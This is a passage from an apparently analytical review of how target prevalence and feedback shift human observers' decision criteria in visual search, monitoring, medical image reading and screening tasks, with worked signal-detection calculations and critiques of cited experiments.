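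Out of 1,000 displays, 900 have a target. In 375 of these it is among the first ten items, so the searcher finds it. That leaves 525 displays with an undiscovered target and 100 with none, and the probability that a target is present is 525/625, or 0.84. In general, if p is the prevalence and u is the number of unchecked items,

P(target, given nothing found) = (p × u/24) / (p × u/24 + 1 − p)

The error matters most when targets are common:

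| Prevalence | Simple model, 10 of 24 items cleared | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 0.292 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.525 | 0.840 |

Students said "present" less often than even the simple model predicted, so they fell further short of the correct probabilities than the researchers thought. The comparison also assumes that people should guess "present" in proportion to its probability, but with equal payoffs, they would be right most often by always choosing the more likely answer. That means saying "present" at 90% prevalence whenever three or more items remain unchecked, and saying "absent" at 50% prevalence as soon as one item proves to be a distractor.

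The researchers suggest that students had good reason to guess "present" less often, because attention goes first to the items that look most like the target. The first ten of the 24 items checked would then include the target more often than ten random items would. But for 0.525 to be the right answer at 90% prevalence, those ten would have to include the target 88% of the time when it was present, compared with 42% in a random order. That seems unlikely, because a T and an L are made of the same two strokes. People may also take in some items without looking straight at them. Or they may simply have used the base rate too little, as they did when choosing between two squares of dots.

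The researchers acknowledge that a vanishing display forces a guess, so these results don't prove that people guess when they end a search themselves. They therefore also looked at answers that students gave before any cut-off. False alarms made up 1.3% of these answers when viewing time was unlimited, 4.35% when the display would have vanished after ten fixations and 7.45% when it would have vanished after five. The researchers interpret the increase as guessing, because people who have seen fewer items have had fewer chances to mistake one for a target.

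However, the percentages are based on very different numbers of answers (3,539, 713 and 255). With a limit of five fixations, the display vanishes before people can finish most of the long searches that would have ended in a correct "absent". Those searches drop out of the denominator, which raises the percentage. The numbers of false alarms were 46, 31 and 19, from roughly equal numbers of trials. These counts rise with the number of items people could inspect, as they would if people were mistaking distractors for targets. The button in Schwark and colleagues' study provides better evidence that people guess in searches they end themselves.

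*The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* (Manavalan, Lee and Vilares, 2026) extends the idea to partly hidden displays, using Bayesian decision theory. In a conference abstract, Lee and Vilares describe 56 people who searched for a T among Ls with 0%, 30% or 60% of the display visible, at 25% or 50% prevalence. In theory, a searcher who sees none of the display can rely only on prevalence, while one who sees 60% of it and finds no T should lower a 50% chance of a target to about 29%. The participants' decisions broadly followed this Bayesian pattern.

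Guessing is compatible with the two thresholds, since people can accept weaker evidence for each item and also guess "present" when they give up. Guessing might also explain part of why "absent" responses are slow, because if people guess "present" after their shorter unsuccessful searches, only the longer ones end in "absent". False alarms from misidentified items and from guesses need different handling. A supervisor can ask a screener who mistook a hairdryer for a gun to point to the item, and then check it, but a screener who guessed has no item to point to.

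### Monitoring without separate trials

A baggage screener has to say yes or no to each bag, but someone watching a radar display, a swimming pool or a bank of security cameras responds only when something appears. Chan and Chan designed a task of this second kind. In their first experiment, students watched 35 discs that kept changing colour, and pressed the space bar when one turned a particular green, which lasted two seconds. A 15-minute session contained either 60 green targets or 10.

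Students missed a larger share of the rare targets and responded more slowly to the ones they caught. But they didn't raise more false alarms when targets were frequent, and this held in three further experiments. The second and third experiments used tilted bars and had two kinds of target, colour and orientation, with one frequent and the other rare in the same session. The fourth used only orientation targets.

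| Experiment | Frequent and rare targets per session | Session length | Extra misses when rare | Average false alarms per session | Bayes factor for no effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 10 | 15 minutes | 7.2 points | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 60 and 10, mixed | 15 minutes | 12.1 points | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60 and 10, mixed | 10 minutes | 7.6 points | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 42 and 7 | 7 minutes | 8.2 points | 1.3 | 2.0 |

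The Bayes factor in the last column measures how many times better the data fit no effect than an effect. It is the inverse of the one Chan and Chan report. Values above 3 are conventionally considered substantial evidence, so only the first two experiments provide much evidence that false alarms stayed the same, and the other two are nearly neutral.

Chan and Chan offer three possible explanations. One is that there were too few false alarms for a drop to show, and some of those may have been stray key presses. They think this played a small part at most.

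The experimenters also had to compare counts of false alarms instead of rates. A false alarm rate requires a number of cases without a target, and a continuous display has no separate cases. If both sessions produce the same number of false alarms, the frequent session has the higher rate because it has less time without a target. The experimenters accepted a response to each target for 2.9 seconds, so 60 targets took up about 174 of the 900 seconds and ten took up 29. The same count over the remaining time gives a rate roughly 20% higher in the frequent session, a modest rise for a sixfold difference in target rate. But this estimate depends entirely on how one divides up the time. Each 15-second stretch of the frequent session had a target, so slices of that length would leave no target-free cases.

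The third explanation, which draws on Schwark and colleagues' work, is that it makes sense to guess that a target is present when a trial is ending and an answer is due. Someone watching a continuous display can keep watching instead. If most false alarms in ordinary searches are such guesses, removing the trials should remove most of the effect. I find this the most persuasive of the three, but Chan and Chan proposed it after seeing the results and haven't tested it directly.

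Even without bets, a more liberal criterion for each item should lead students to accept more distractors. The colours may have prevented this, because no distractor came within 45 degrees of the target green on the colour wheel, so a student could accept much weaker evidence without mistaking a distractor for a target. The misses may have occurred because a student who needs more evidence takes longer to respond, and the target disappears after two seconds. Chan and Chan attribute the misses to a shift in criterion, by analogy with earlier work. Their data can't confirm this, because more misses with unchanged false alarms would normally count as lower sensitivity.

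A general loss of alertness is a less likely cause. Students missed more of the rare kind of target even when both kinds appeared in the same session, and they must have been equally alert for both. In the fourth experiment, students also had to report brief flashes of the screen. They did this about equally well at both target rates, although each session had only seven flashes.

Distractors that resemble targets can reverse the usual effect of prevalence on false alarms. Chan and Chan discuss an experiment by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues in which people watched 108 colour-changing squares for 40 seconds at a time, and some distractors came close to the target colour. Prevalence had no effect on misses, but false alarms rose from about 20% at high prevalence to about 60% at low prevalence. Chan and Chan suggest that people who saw more targets learned to tell them from similar distractors.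 If so, frequent targets improved sensitivity enough to outweigh any shift in criterion.

*The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) also found that people do worse with rare targets when they monitor continuously. Observers watched grey discs fade in and out and reported any that stayed faint for too long. Half the observers also had to report an occasional red circle, an extra task borrowed from lifeguarding. The extra task narrowed the gap between rare and frequent targets, but only because observers missed more of the frequent ones.

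Adding a second kind of target did not help in Chan and Chan's experiments either. Students missed 12.5% of the colour targets when they looked only for colour, and 35.5% when they also looked for orientation, even though the second display had fewer items. This comparison is rough because the two groups saw different displays. With identical displays, misses of orientation targets rose from 15.4% to 26.2%.

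A radar watch isn't divided into trials, so two of the ways prevalence affects a baggage search don't apply. The operator can't end the watch early by deciding that nothing is there, and never has to guess that a target is present because an answer is due. Prevalence can still affect the criterion the operator applies to each track and what the operator has learned about telling hostile tracks from friendly ones.

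It also makes prevalence harder to define. Vigilance researchers distinguish the number of events per hour from the share of events that are targets. One hostile track an hour is 10% of the traffic if ten tracks cross the display and 0.1% if a thousand do. Chan and Chan varied how often targets appeared but not the number of other events, so their results don't show whether an operator would respond to the event rate or the share of targets.

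The earlier calculation for a crew trained on mostly hostile tracks assumes that the crew judges every track separately. The monitoring experiments suggest that a crew on an open watch, which reports a track only when it looks wrong, would raise fewer false alarms than calculated. Requiring the crew to label each track hostile or friendly would bring back separate judgements and the pressure to guess. This is an inference from experiments in which students watched coloured shapes, and none of these experiments tested radar operators.

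## How feedback changes the effect of rarity

A crew on watch seldom learns straight away whether a track it labelled friendly was friendly. In many experiments on rare targets, however, participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Without this feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and people may become more willing to say "target" as targets become rarer.

### A category that widens

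In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each. The dots ranged in colour from very purple to very blue. The students pressed a key to label each dot "blue" or "not blue", and received no feedback. In one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. In the other, that share started at 50%, began to fall after 200 dots, and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot on.

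The students in the second group called more of the in-between dots blue at the end than they had at the start, while the group with a constant mix answered as before. A low-prevalence effect would have had the opposite result, making the second group more reluctant to say "blue". Levari and colleagues named the second group's shift prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category to include more borderline cases when its members become rare.

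The category also widened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop came in a single step. It widened when they asked students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The category narrowed when blue dots became more common.

Two further studies tested judgements other than colour. In one, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. As the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, the students called more of the ambiguous faces threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals after the share of clearly unethical ones fell from a third to about 4%.

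It is hard to say how far the boundary moved. The main statistic in each study measures whether answers came to depend more steeply on colour (or threat, or ethics), not whether the boundary shifted, so the evidence for a shift is mostly in the plotted curves. By that statistic, the effect was about 30% smaller with the cash offer than with no request for consistency, and about 27% larger with the request alone. Neither figure should be given much weight.

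Levari and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, because no one can say objectively which dots are blue or which faces are threatening. For the same reason, widening a category isn't always a mistake. In their example, a shopper sensibly starts to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. But it is an error for a radiologist to start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because real tumours have become scarce.

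### The same task with and without feedback

The dot task differed from a baggage search in that participants judged one item at a time, the category had no agreed boundary, and nobody gave feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, kept the dot task but varied the feedback. Each participant, recruited online, judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the remaining 400 were, and participants were not told about the change.

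The analysis covered 51 people. With feedback, they said "blue" less often at 10% prevalence than at 50%, for every shade, but without feedback they said it more often. To calculate d' and c, Lyu and colleagues split the colour range in the middle and counted a "blue" response to anything on the purple side as a false alarm. By this measure, the criterion became more conservative with feedback and more liberal without it, while d' stayed largely the same.

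A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"). Participants first read definitions and saw examples, so the category was less open to personal taste than "blue". Feedback again made people more conservative when Boubas became rare. Without feedback, the result depended on which condition came first. People who started without feedback widened the category, as with the dots. People who had feedback first did not widen it, but kept the strict criterion they had learned when Boubas were rare, even though half of the shapes were Boubas again for the first 200 trials of the new condition. This order effect was weaker with the dots, where people who had feedback first were stricter afterwards but still widened the category as blue dots became rare.

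In two of the comparisons with shapes, sensitivity (d') fell by about 0.25 as Boubas became rare, from 2.59 to 2.33 with feedback and from 2.51 to 2.26 without. When feedback made people strict, they also missed some of the most obvious targets, which a modest shift in criterion wouldn't explain. Lyu and colleagues suspect people answered too quickly, since responses in the feedback conditions were 31 milliseconds faster at low prevalence for dots and 57 milliseconds faster for shapes.

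Practice and fatigue increased as prevalence fell, and neither experiment had a comparison group for whom prevalence stayed at 50%. But practice and fatigue can't easily explain shifts in opposite directions. A bigger uncertainty is what people learned from the feedback, since they could use it to learn both how rare targets were and where the experimenters drew the line between blue and purple. Lyu and colleagues note that people's boundaries varied more without feedback, because each person was free to decide what counted as blue.

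### What people might be monitoring

Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to behave the same way at low prevalence as at high prevalence, and use whatever information they have to check that they are doing so. Without feedback, they know only how often they have pressed each key. When targets become rare, they notice that they are saying "yes" less often. They can't tell whether there are fewer targets or they have become too strict, so they start saying "yes" more readily. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes. When targets are rare, most of these mistakes are false alarms because most cases contain no target, so people say "yes" less readily.

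A calculation shows how strong these opposing pressures are. Suppose an observer has d' = 2 and a neutral criterion, and prevalence drops from 50% to 10%. If the criterion stays where it is, "yes" answers fall from 50% to 23% of all answers, and false alarms go from equaling misses to outnumbering them nine to one. The table shows where the observer would end up after fully correcting either change.

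| What the observer does at 10% prevalence | c | Misses | False alarms | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old criterion | 0 | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| Restores the old share of "yes" answers | −0.87 | 3% | 45% | 50% |
| Makes misses and false alarms equally numerous | 0.72 | 39% | 4% | 10% |
| Makes the fewest errors in total | 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 6% |

An observer who makes as many misses as false alarms says "yes" as often as targets occur. This matching strategy has been proposed to explain why people shift their criterion less than an ideal observer does. People who track their errors and try to balance them could therefore shift their criterion in the direction seen at low prevalence, but by less than the ideal amount, as is typical.

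Levari and colleagues favour another explanation for the widening, that people judge each item against the ones they have seen recently. An in-between dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. Results from the students who knew in advance that blue dots would become less common support this explanation. These students knew why they were pressing "blue" less often and had no need to compensate, yet they still widened the category. Lyu and colleagues answer that people often make poor use of base rates even when they know them. That may be so, but it is an extra assumption, and comparison with recent items predicts the result without it. Comparison can't explain why people with feedback became stricter than they had been at 50% prevalence, so at least two processes are probably involved.

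### Cells, skin lesions, faces and roads

In tasks more realistic than those using dots and shapes, withholding feedback usually removes the conservative shift but seldom produces a clear liberal one.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports the largest test, in which 803 people, many of them medical students, used a phone app to judge whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, with either 50% or 20% melanoma, and the app didn't tell people the prevalence. Only some blocks gave feedback after each image. With feedback, people were clearly more conservative at 20% than at 50%, but without it their criterion hardly changed.

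In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals (mostly laboratory technologists) to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Each participant judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. The researchers didn't tell participants the prevalence, which fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120 images.

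| Task | Observers | Feedback | c at 50% | c at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | App users | None | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Blast cells | 13 novices | None | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blast cells | 9 professionals | None | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Blast cells | 25 novices | After each image | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Blast cells | 21 professionals | After each image | 0.01 | 0.27 |

For blast cells, the rows without feedback include only people who did that condition first, because feedback had already shaped the others' criterion. The last two rows are calculated from the coefficients of the published regression. All three changes without feedback are in the liberal direction, but none is statistically significant. With 13 and 9 people, the blast-cell groups were too small to rule out a moderate shift. The skin-lesion result is more informative because it comes from about 2,000 blocks, and it suggests that any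 liberal shift in that task was tiny.

With feedback, the professionals shifted less than the novices. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that experience makes them more resistant to prevalence. A simpler explanation is that they could tell the cells apart better, with a d' of about 1.6 compared with 0.6 for novices, and so had less need to rely on prevalence. With equal payoffs, the ideal criterion at 20% prevalence is about 0.86 for the professionals and 2.35 for the novices. The professionals moved roughly 30% of the way to their ideal and the novices roughly 25%, so by that standard the professionals weren't more resistant to prevalence.

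The skin lesion results also offer some support for the idea that people balance their errors. Feedback made people more conservative at 20% prevalence but more liberal at 50%. Without feedback, their criterion was 0.34, which produces more false alarms than misses at 20% prevalence and more misses than false alarms at 50%. Someone trying to even out the errors would therefore shift in the same directions as these people did. Wolfe remarks that a neutral criterion would already make the errors equal at 50%, so people must have had some other reason to shift, but their criterion without feedback wasn't neutral.

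Results for face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, are mixed. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe summarise three studies without trial-level feedback, of which one found a liberal shift, one a small liberal shift, and one no significant change. They also cite a fingerprint-matching study in which rarity made people conservative with feedback and had no effect without it.

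The pattern is similar in driving. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) draws on experiments in which people watched road videos for a third of a second and judged whether they needed to act at once to avoid a collision. Most of the experiments compared 50% hazard prevalence with 4%. According to Caruso and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, and people without feedback were more willing to report a hazard than those with it but did not show a true reversal of the effect.

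Results from visual search are less consistent. The conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports a search for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare and gave up sooner on displays without one. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox interprets this as a widening of the category. However, if people had only become more willing to report a target, they should also have missed fewer, and more false alarms with unchanged misses would normally mean lower sensitivity. The abstract gives no error rates, so readers can't check which description fits better.

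Other searches without feedback still produced the usual effect. Caruso and colleagues describe two very similar baggage searches by Wolfe's group, one with trial-level feedback and one without. Rarity increased misses in both, and more so with feedback. The meta-analysis also linked feedback to a larger shift, but the difference was too small to suggest that searches without feedback generally reverse the effect.

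### Knowing that targets are rare

People can learn that targets are rare without feedback on their answers. Fleck and Mitroff's observers knew when targets would be rare and became much more conservative without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which observers were told the prevalence before each block of blood-cell images. Without feedback, both novices and experts became more conservative when blast cells were rare. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory also had no immediate feedback, but they knew that few of the women they screened had cancer.

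Feedback therefore seems to work largely by showing people the base rate, and any other reliable source of that information may have the same effect. The exception is the students who widened what they counted as blue even after being warned that blue dots would become less common. The warning gave no figure, and "blue" has no agreed boundary. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that a clear standard matters. People who know what a gun looks like can conclude that guns are scarce when they stop seeing them, whereas people who are unsure what counts as blue may doubt their own judgement. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing different tasks, and no study has systematically varied how clear the standard is.

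Caruso and colleagues argue that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce. This could be true for newcomers who don't know the base rate, but experienced screeners already know that bombs are rare, and a lack of feedback may do little to change that expectation.

### Feedback that exaggerates misses

If people adjust to the errors they see, changing which errors they see should shift their criterion. Schwark and colleagues tested this in 2012 by telling people searching for rare targets that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The searchers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms.

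Caruso and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota in which people searched mammograms where cancer was rare. After each block, they received a summary that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. They became so willing to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. The meta-analysis detected no effect of feedback given after each block, but the mammogram study suggests that such feedback can shift the criterion strongly if it shows an alarming number of misses.

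False feedback can shift people's response criterion in either direction. Wolfe describes a memory experiment by Han and Dobbins (2008) in which people became more conservative when told that their misses were correct, and more liberal when told that their false alarms were correct.

False feedback has problems as a remedy for missed threats. Schwark and colleagues acknowledge that deceiving people may be unethical, and Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback would keep working once people knew the information was unreliable. It also improves detection by shifting the criterion, so it increases false alarms along with hits, as an honest instruction to be less strict would.

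### When the truth comes late, selectively or never

Han and Dobbins's first condition resembles ordinary work in many jobs. An airport screener who flags a bag soon finds out what was in it, because a colleague opens it. But a screener who clears a bag with a weapon in it will probably never know, as Wolfe points out, so the miss looks to the screener like a correct decision.

If people balance their misses against their false alarms, feedback limited to flagged cases should make them stricter than full feedback would. Suppose an operator has d' = 2 and 2% of cases are targets. At a neutral criterion, false alarms far outnumber misses, so the operator has good reason to become stricter with either kind of feedback. At a criterion of 1.25, every thousand cases produce about 12 false alarms, 12 misses and 8 hits. An operator with full feedback can stop there, but one who learns only about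 flagged cases sees none of the misses and still has a reason to become stricter. This prediction is inferred from a proposed mechanism, and none of the experiments described here tested feedback limited to flagged cases.

Learning only about misses should have the opposite effect on operators, as it did when experimenters exaggerated misses. A supervisor who slips known targets into the work and reports the results at once would create a mild version of this. Lyu and colleagues propose adding such test cases because the correct answers are available immediately. But if every test case is a target, the operator learns about hits and misses but never about false alarms, and may become more liberal than the supervisor intended. Including known non-targets would avoid this but add to the caseload. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown.

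The effect of delayed feedback is harder to predict. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that delay disrupts the gradual learning people do without noticing, but leaves deliberate learning intact. If the low-prevalence effect comes mainly from this unnoticed learning, an operator who learns the truth weeks later may not drift towards a strict criterion as laboratory observers do. A monthly report could still lead the operator to deliberately change how they work, particularly if it lists the misses.

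Operators who never learn whether their decisions were correct have to rely on what they believe about the base rate and on how often they say "target". If they know that hostile tracks are rare, they will probably be conservative from the start. The blood-cell professionals, who began with a criterion of 0.37 before receiving any feedback, may be an example. The larger risk may then be an unannounced change in prevalence. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20% without feedback, neither novices nor professionals reliably adjusted their criterion, and an operator might be just as slow to notice that hostile tracks have become more common in their sector.

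## What observers carry over when target frequency changes

A crew that trains on mostly hostile tracks starts its first quiet watch expecting hostile tracks to be common. In vigilance experiments published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley had people practise at one signal rate and then keep watch at another. When signals were rare on the watch, detections fell more steeply over time among people who had practised with frequent signals. Some of the decline that looks like tiredness may therefore come from observers adjusting their criterion to the true signal rate.

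How quickly observers adjust to a new target frequency depends on how they estimate it. They could rely on the last few cases, the frequency over a much longer period, or what someone has told them.

### How long the old rate lasts

When prevalence rose and fell smoothly in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment, observers lagged behind it, and the size of the lag suggested they were averaging over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) looked for the influence of shorter runs of trials in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*. Fifteen novices searched simulated baggage for guns and knives in three blocks of 300 trials, with targets in 6%, 50% or 94% of bags. They weren't told the prevalence but got feedback after every answer, and their estimates at the end of each block were accurate (7%, 55% and 92% on average).

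Prevalence had its usual effects across blocks. Misses fell from 15% at the lowest prevalence to 2% at the highest, and the average time to answer "absent" rose from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. But within a block, the number of targets that happened to appear in the last 5, 7, 10 or 20 bags made no reliable difference.

A small effect of recent trials did appear in a larger dataset from 20 people who searched for a T among Ls for 600 trials at 50% prevalence. "Absent" answers took 2.8 milliseconds longer for every extra percentage point of targets in the last ten trials. The slope was the same in the 50% baggage block but wasn't statistically reliable there.

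These slopes allow a rough check on the figure of four dozen. Between the 6% and 94% blocks, "absent" answers slowed by about 17.5 milliseconds per percentage point. If people average equally over the last n trials, the last ten should produce 10/n of the full effect. Setting 10/n equal to 2.8/17.5 gives an n of about 60. Because the full effect is much steeper at high prevalence than at low, n could be anywhere from about 25 to 100, but it is clearly more than ten.

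By this estimate, a crew would lose the habits of its drill within the first hundred tracks of a watch. Other evidence measures the adjustment in targets seen rather than total tracks. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) describes an experiment in which prevalence changed halfway through 600 trials and response times adjusted within ten target trials, whether the targets came close together or far apart. Ten targets take about 20 trials at 50% prevalence, 500 at 2%, and 50,000 at one in 5,000. People can surely learn that targets have become rare without seeing ten of them, so adjustment can't depend only on the number of targets seen. That number may matter more when an operator used to seeing few hostile tracks has to learn that they have become common.

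Both estimates also come from laboratory searches, and in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments people were told immediately whether a target had been present. Operators who don't get this feedback may keep an old criterion for longer, as people did in Lyu and colleagues' task with rounded shapes after the feedback stopped.

### Being told that the rate has changed

Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that telling people how likely a target is can adjust the estimate they build from experience but can't override it. In their second experiment, a cue before each trial gave the true probability of a target on that trial, while the overall prevalence of the block was 20%, 50% or 80%. The cue had a modest effect on how long people searched before answering "absent", much smaller than the prevalence effect as a whole.

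Whether cues also affect misses is disputed. In experiments by Lau and Huang (2010), which Ishibashi and colleagues describe, the background colour told observers whether the chance of a target was 10% or 50%. Observers searched for longer when the colour indicated the higher chance, but their miss rate followed the overall prevalence, even when the colours were always accurate. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, found that cues changed the miss rate and the criterion as well as the search time. So people don't ignore what they are told, but experience usually seems to affect them more.

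The two influences may also work separately. In *Dissociation in decision bias mechanism between probabilistic information and previous decision*, people tried to detect an ambiguous visual target. A probability cue changed their answers whether or not a target was present, while their previous decision affected them only when a target was present. The two effects didn't interact, and they were associated with different patterns of brain activity.

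Tai and colleagues tested experience against instruction in a task closer to an emergency. Forty-eight students played firefighters, walking on a motion platform through a smoke-filled virtual building. They had to remove explosive cylinders and then rescue a trapped person within two and a half minutes. The building held 25 cylinders, and the explosive ones were slightly narrower than one kind of harmless cylinder and wider than another. Half the students trained with an average of two explosive cylinders (8% of the total) and half with six (24%). Half of each group was then tested with two and half with six. Before the test, the experimenters truthfully told the students to expect "far fewer", "a lot more" or "a similar number" of explosive cylinders.

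Among students tested with two explosive cylinders, those who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, despite an accurate warning. Among students tested with six, the number they had trained with made no detectable difference. Misses were rare in every group, so the study can't show whether people who train with few hazards go on to miss more when hazards become common.

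The alarms, threatened explosions and slower walking speed of the high-stress sessions did not change this pattern. Students rated those sessions harder to cope with than the calm ones (4.9 out of 10, against 2.9), but their heart rates and facial muscle activity were about the same in both.

Tai and colleagues interpret the extra removals as a liberal criterion that was slow to adjust. The warning may also have failed partly because it was vague. "Far fewer" than six could mean four, whereas students who had trained with two and heard "a similar number" knew almost exactly what to expect. Students who trained with six explosive cylinders had also seen fewer of the large harmless cylinders, about seven per building instead of eleven. These were the hardest to tell apart from the explosives, and students who had seen fewer of them may have been worse at recognising them, which would be a difference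 in sensitivity. Tai and colleagues could not calculate d' or c from this task.

Removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time, while leaving an explosive one meant failure, so students had little reason to become stricter. The result is more striking because explosive cylinders disappeared with a "ding" and harmless ones in silence. The task description doesn't limit this sound to training, so students could probably hear that they were removing the wrong cylinders. However, they received no summary after each test trial, and the published averages don't show whether the extra removals faded over the six test trials. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had 12 students.

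The direction of this error is worrying for a crew that trains on frequent threats. Tai and colleagues suggest varying the number of hazards during training so that people don't settle on one expectation. A more precise briefing might also help, such as "about one track in 500" instead of "far fewer", although nobody has compared the two in this task.

### Expecting a target and having just seen one

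When targets are frequent, people expect them and get constant practice at seeing them. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, separated expectation from practice. Sixteen people searched for a T among offset Ls in displays that alternated strictly between 95% and 5% prevalence, so they could learn from experience when to expect a target. For one group, the T was always the same colour, so they saw their target often even though it rarely appeared in the low-prevalence displays. For the other group, the T had a different colour in the low-prevalence displays than in the high-prevalence ones, so they had seldom seen the rare target.

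Eye tracking showed how often people looked at a T but failed to report it. The figures below are for a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients of Godwin and colleagues' regression.

| Colour of the T | Looked at but missed, 95% prevalence | Looked at but missed, 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all displays | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Different in rare-target displays | 0.8% | 6.2% |

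Expectation alone produced the increase in the first row, and expectation and a lack of repetition together produced the larger increase in the second. The second effect was about twice the first on the regression scale (−2.08 against −0.99), which led Godwin and colleagues to suggest that expectation and repetition contribute equally. This estimate is rough, because each person saw only 16 rare targets and the 95% interval for the smaller effect runs from about −1.6 to −0.3. Expectation could therefore account for anywhere from a sixth to more than three quarters of the total. The strict alternation may also have encouraged people to press "present" and "absent" in turn, which would make them miss some targets they had looked at.

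Repetition, but not expectation, also affected how long people took to confirm a target after looking at it. They took longer to confirm a rare target only when it had its own colour. If repetition matters this much, telling operators that an unfamiliar type of threat is now likely would give them only part of the benefit of seeing it often.

### When one search affects another

People often do several searches in the same shift, each with its own prevalence. Park, Son and Hyun (2016), a Korean study, examined how decision criteria transfer between perceptually similar searches. It randomly mixed trials from two searches, one on the left of the screen and one on the right, and a symbol showed observers which side came next. One search had a target on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials, depending on the group, and the other always had a target on 50%. Each group had 18 students.

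In one experiment, the two searches looked different. The search with varying prevalence was for a T among Ls, and the neutral one was for a black vertical bar among other bars. Prevalence had its usual effects on the first search and none on the second. In another experiment, the same students looked for a T among Ls in both searches, and the effects carried over to the neutral search. Students whose other search had rare targets missed more in the neutral search, and students whose other search had frequent targets raised more false alarms in it.

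Park and colleagues argue that the carryover was partial, and that students had not simply merged the two searches into one. Their main evidence is how often students said "present".

| Targets in the other search | "Present" answers in that search | "Present" answers in the neutral search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 90% | 83% | 47% |

Students could have used exactly the same criterion in both searches and still produced the large differences between the columns in the top and bottom rows, because the neutral search contained a different number of targets. A student with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% in both searches would produce the top row, and one with rates of 92% and 2% would produce the bottom row. Error rates also showed no detectable difference between the two searches, so students may have applied the same criterion to both.

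Search times are better evidence that students distinguished between the two sides to some extent. The group with rare targets gave up sooner on the side where targets were rare, and the group with frequent targets searched longer on the side where targets were frequent. Park and colleagues caution that the very different numbers of trials could have exaggerated these differences.

The researchers also acknowledge that the search for bars was easier than the search for a T, so the appearance of the items wasn't the only thing that changed between experiments. Still, a difference in location and a reminder before every trial were not enough to protect the neutral search from carryover. An operator who sees exercise tracks and live tracks drawn with the same symbols might likewise apply one criterion to both, but this is a guess based on experiments with letters on a screen.

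### Bursts of frequent targets

If a criterion carries over, supervisors can show people frequent targets so that they bring a more liberal criterion to the rare ones. Wolfe's group tried this in 2007. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. Observers first had 300 training trials with weapons in half of the bags, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this search. Half of the bags in each burst held a weapon, and observers got feedback on every bag.

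With the bursts, observers did not miss a larger share of the rare weapons than of the common ones. They raised more false alarms, while d' stayed about the same. The bursts added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000.

Two later studies used bursts with professionals: cytologists screening for cervical cancer in one, and in the other the newly trained airport screeners whose detection improved in a target-rich set of bags. In both, the criterion became more liberal during the burst and remained so in the rare-target trials that followed. Unlike in the 2007 study, d' also rose. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only for images where rarity had reduced it. That fits the three studies, but the explanation is after the fact, and practice and feedback could have contributed to the screeners' higher d'.

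Chen and Howe estimate that the benefit lasts only a few dozen trials, which agrees with the length of history that Ishibashi and colleagues inferred. A burst at the start of a shift would therefore help little by the end of it.

The frequent targets must also resemble the rare ones. In one of the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but showing a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%.

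### Projected threats and probe trials

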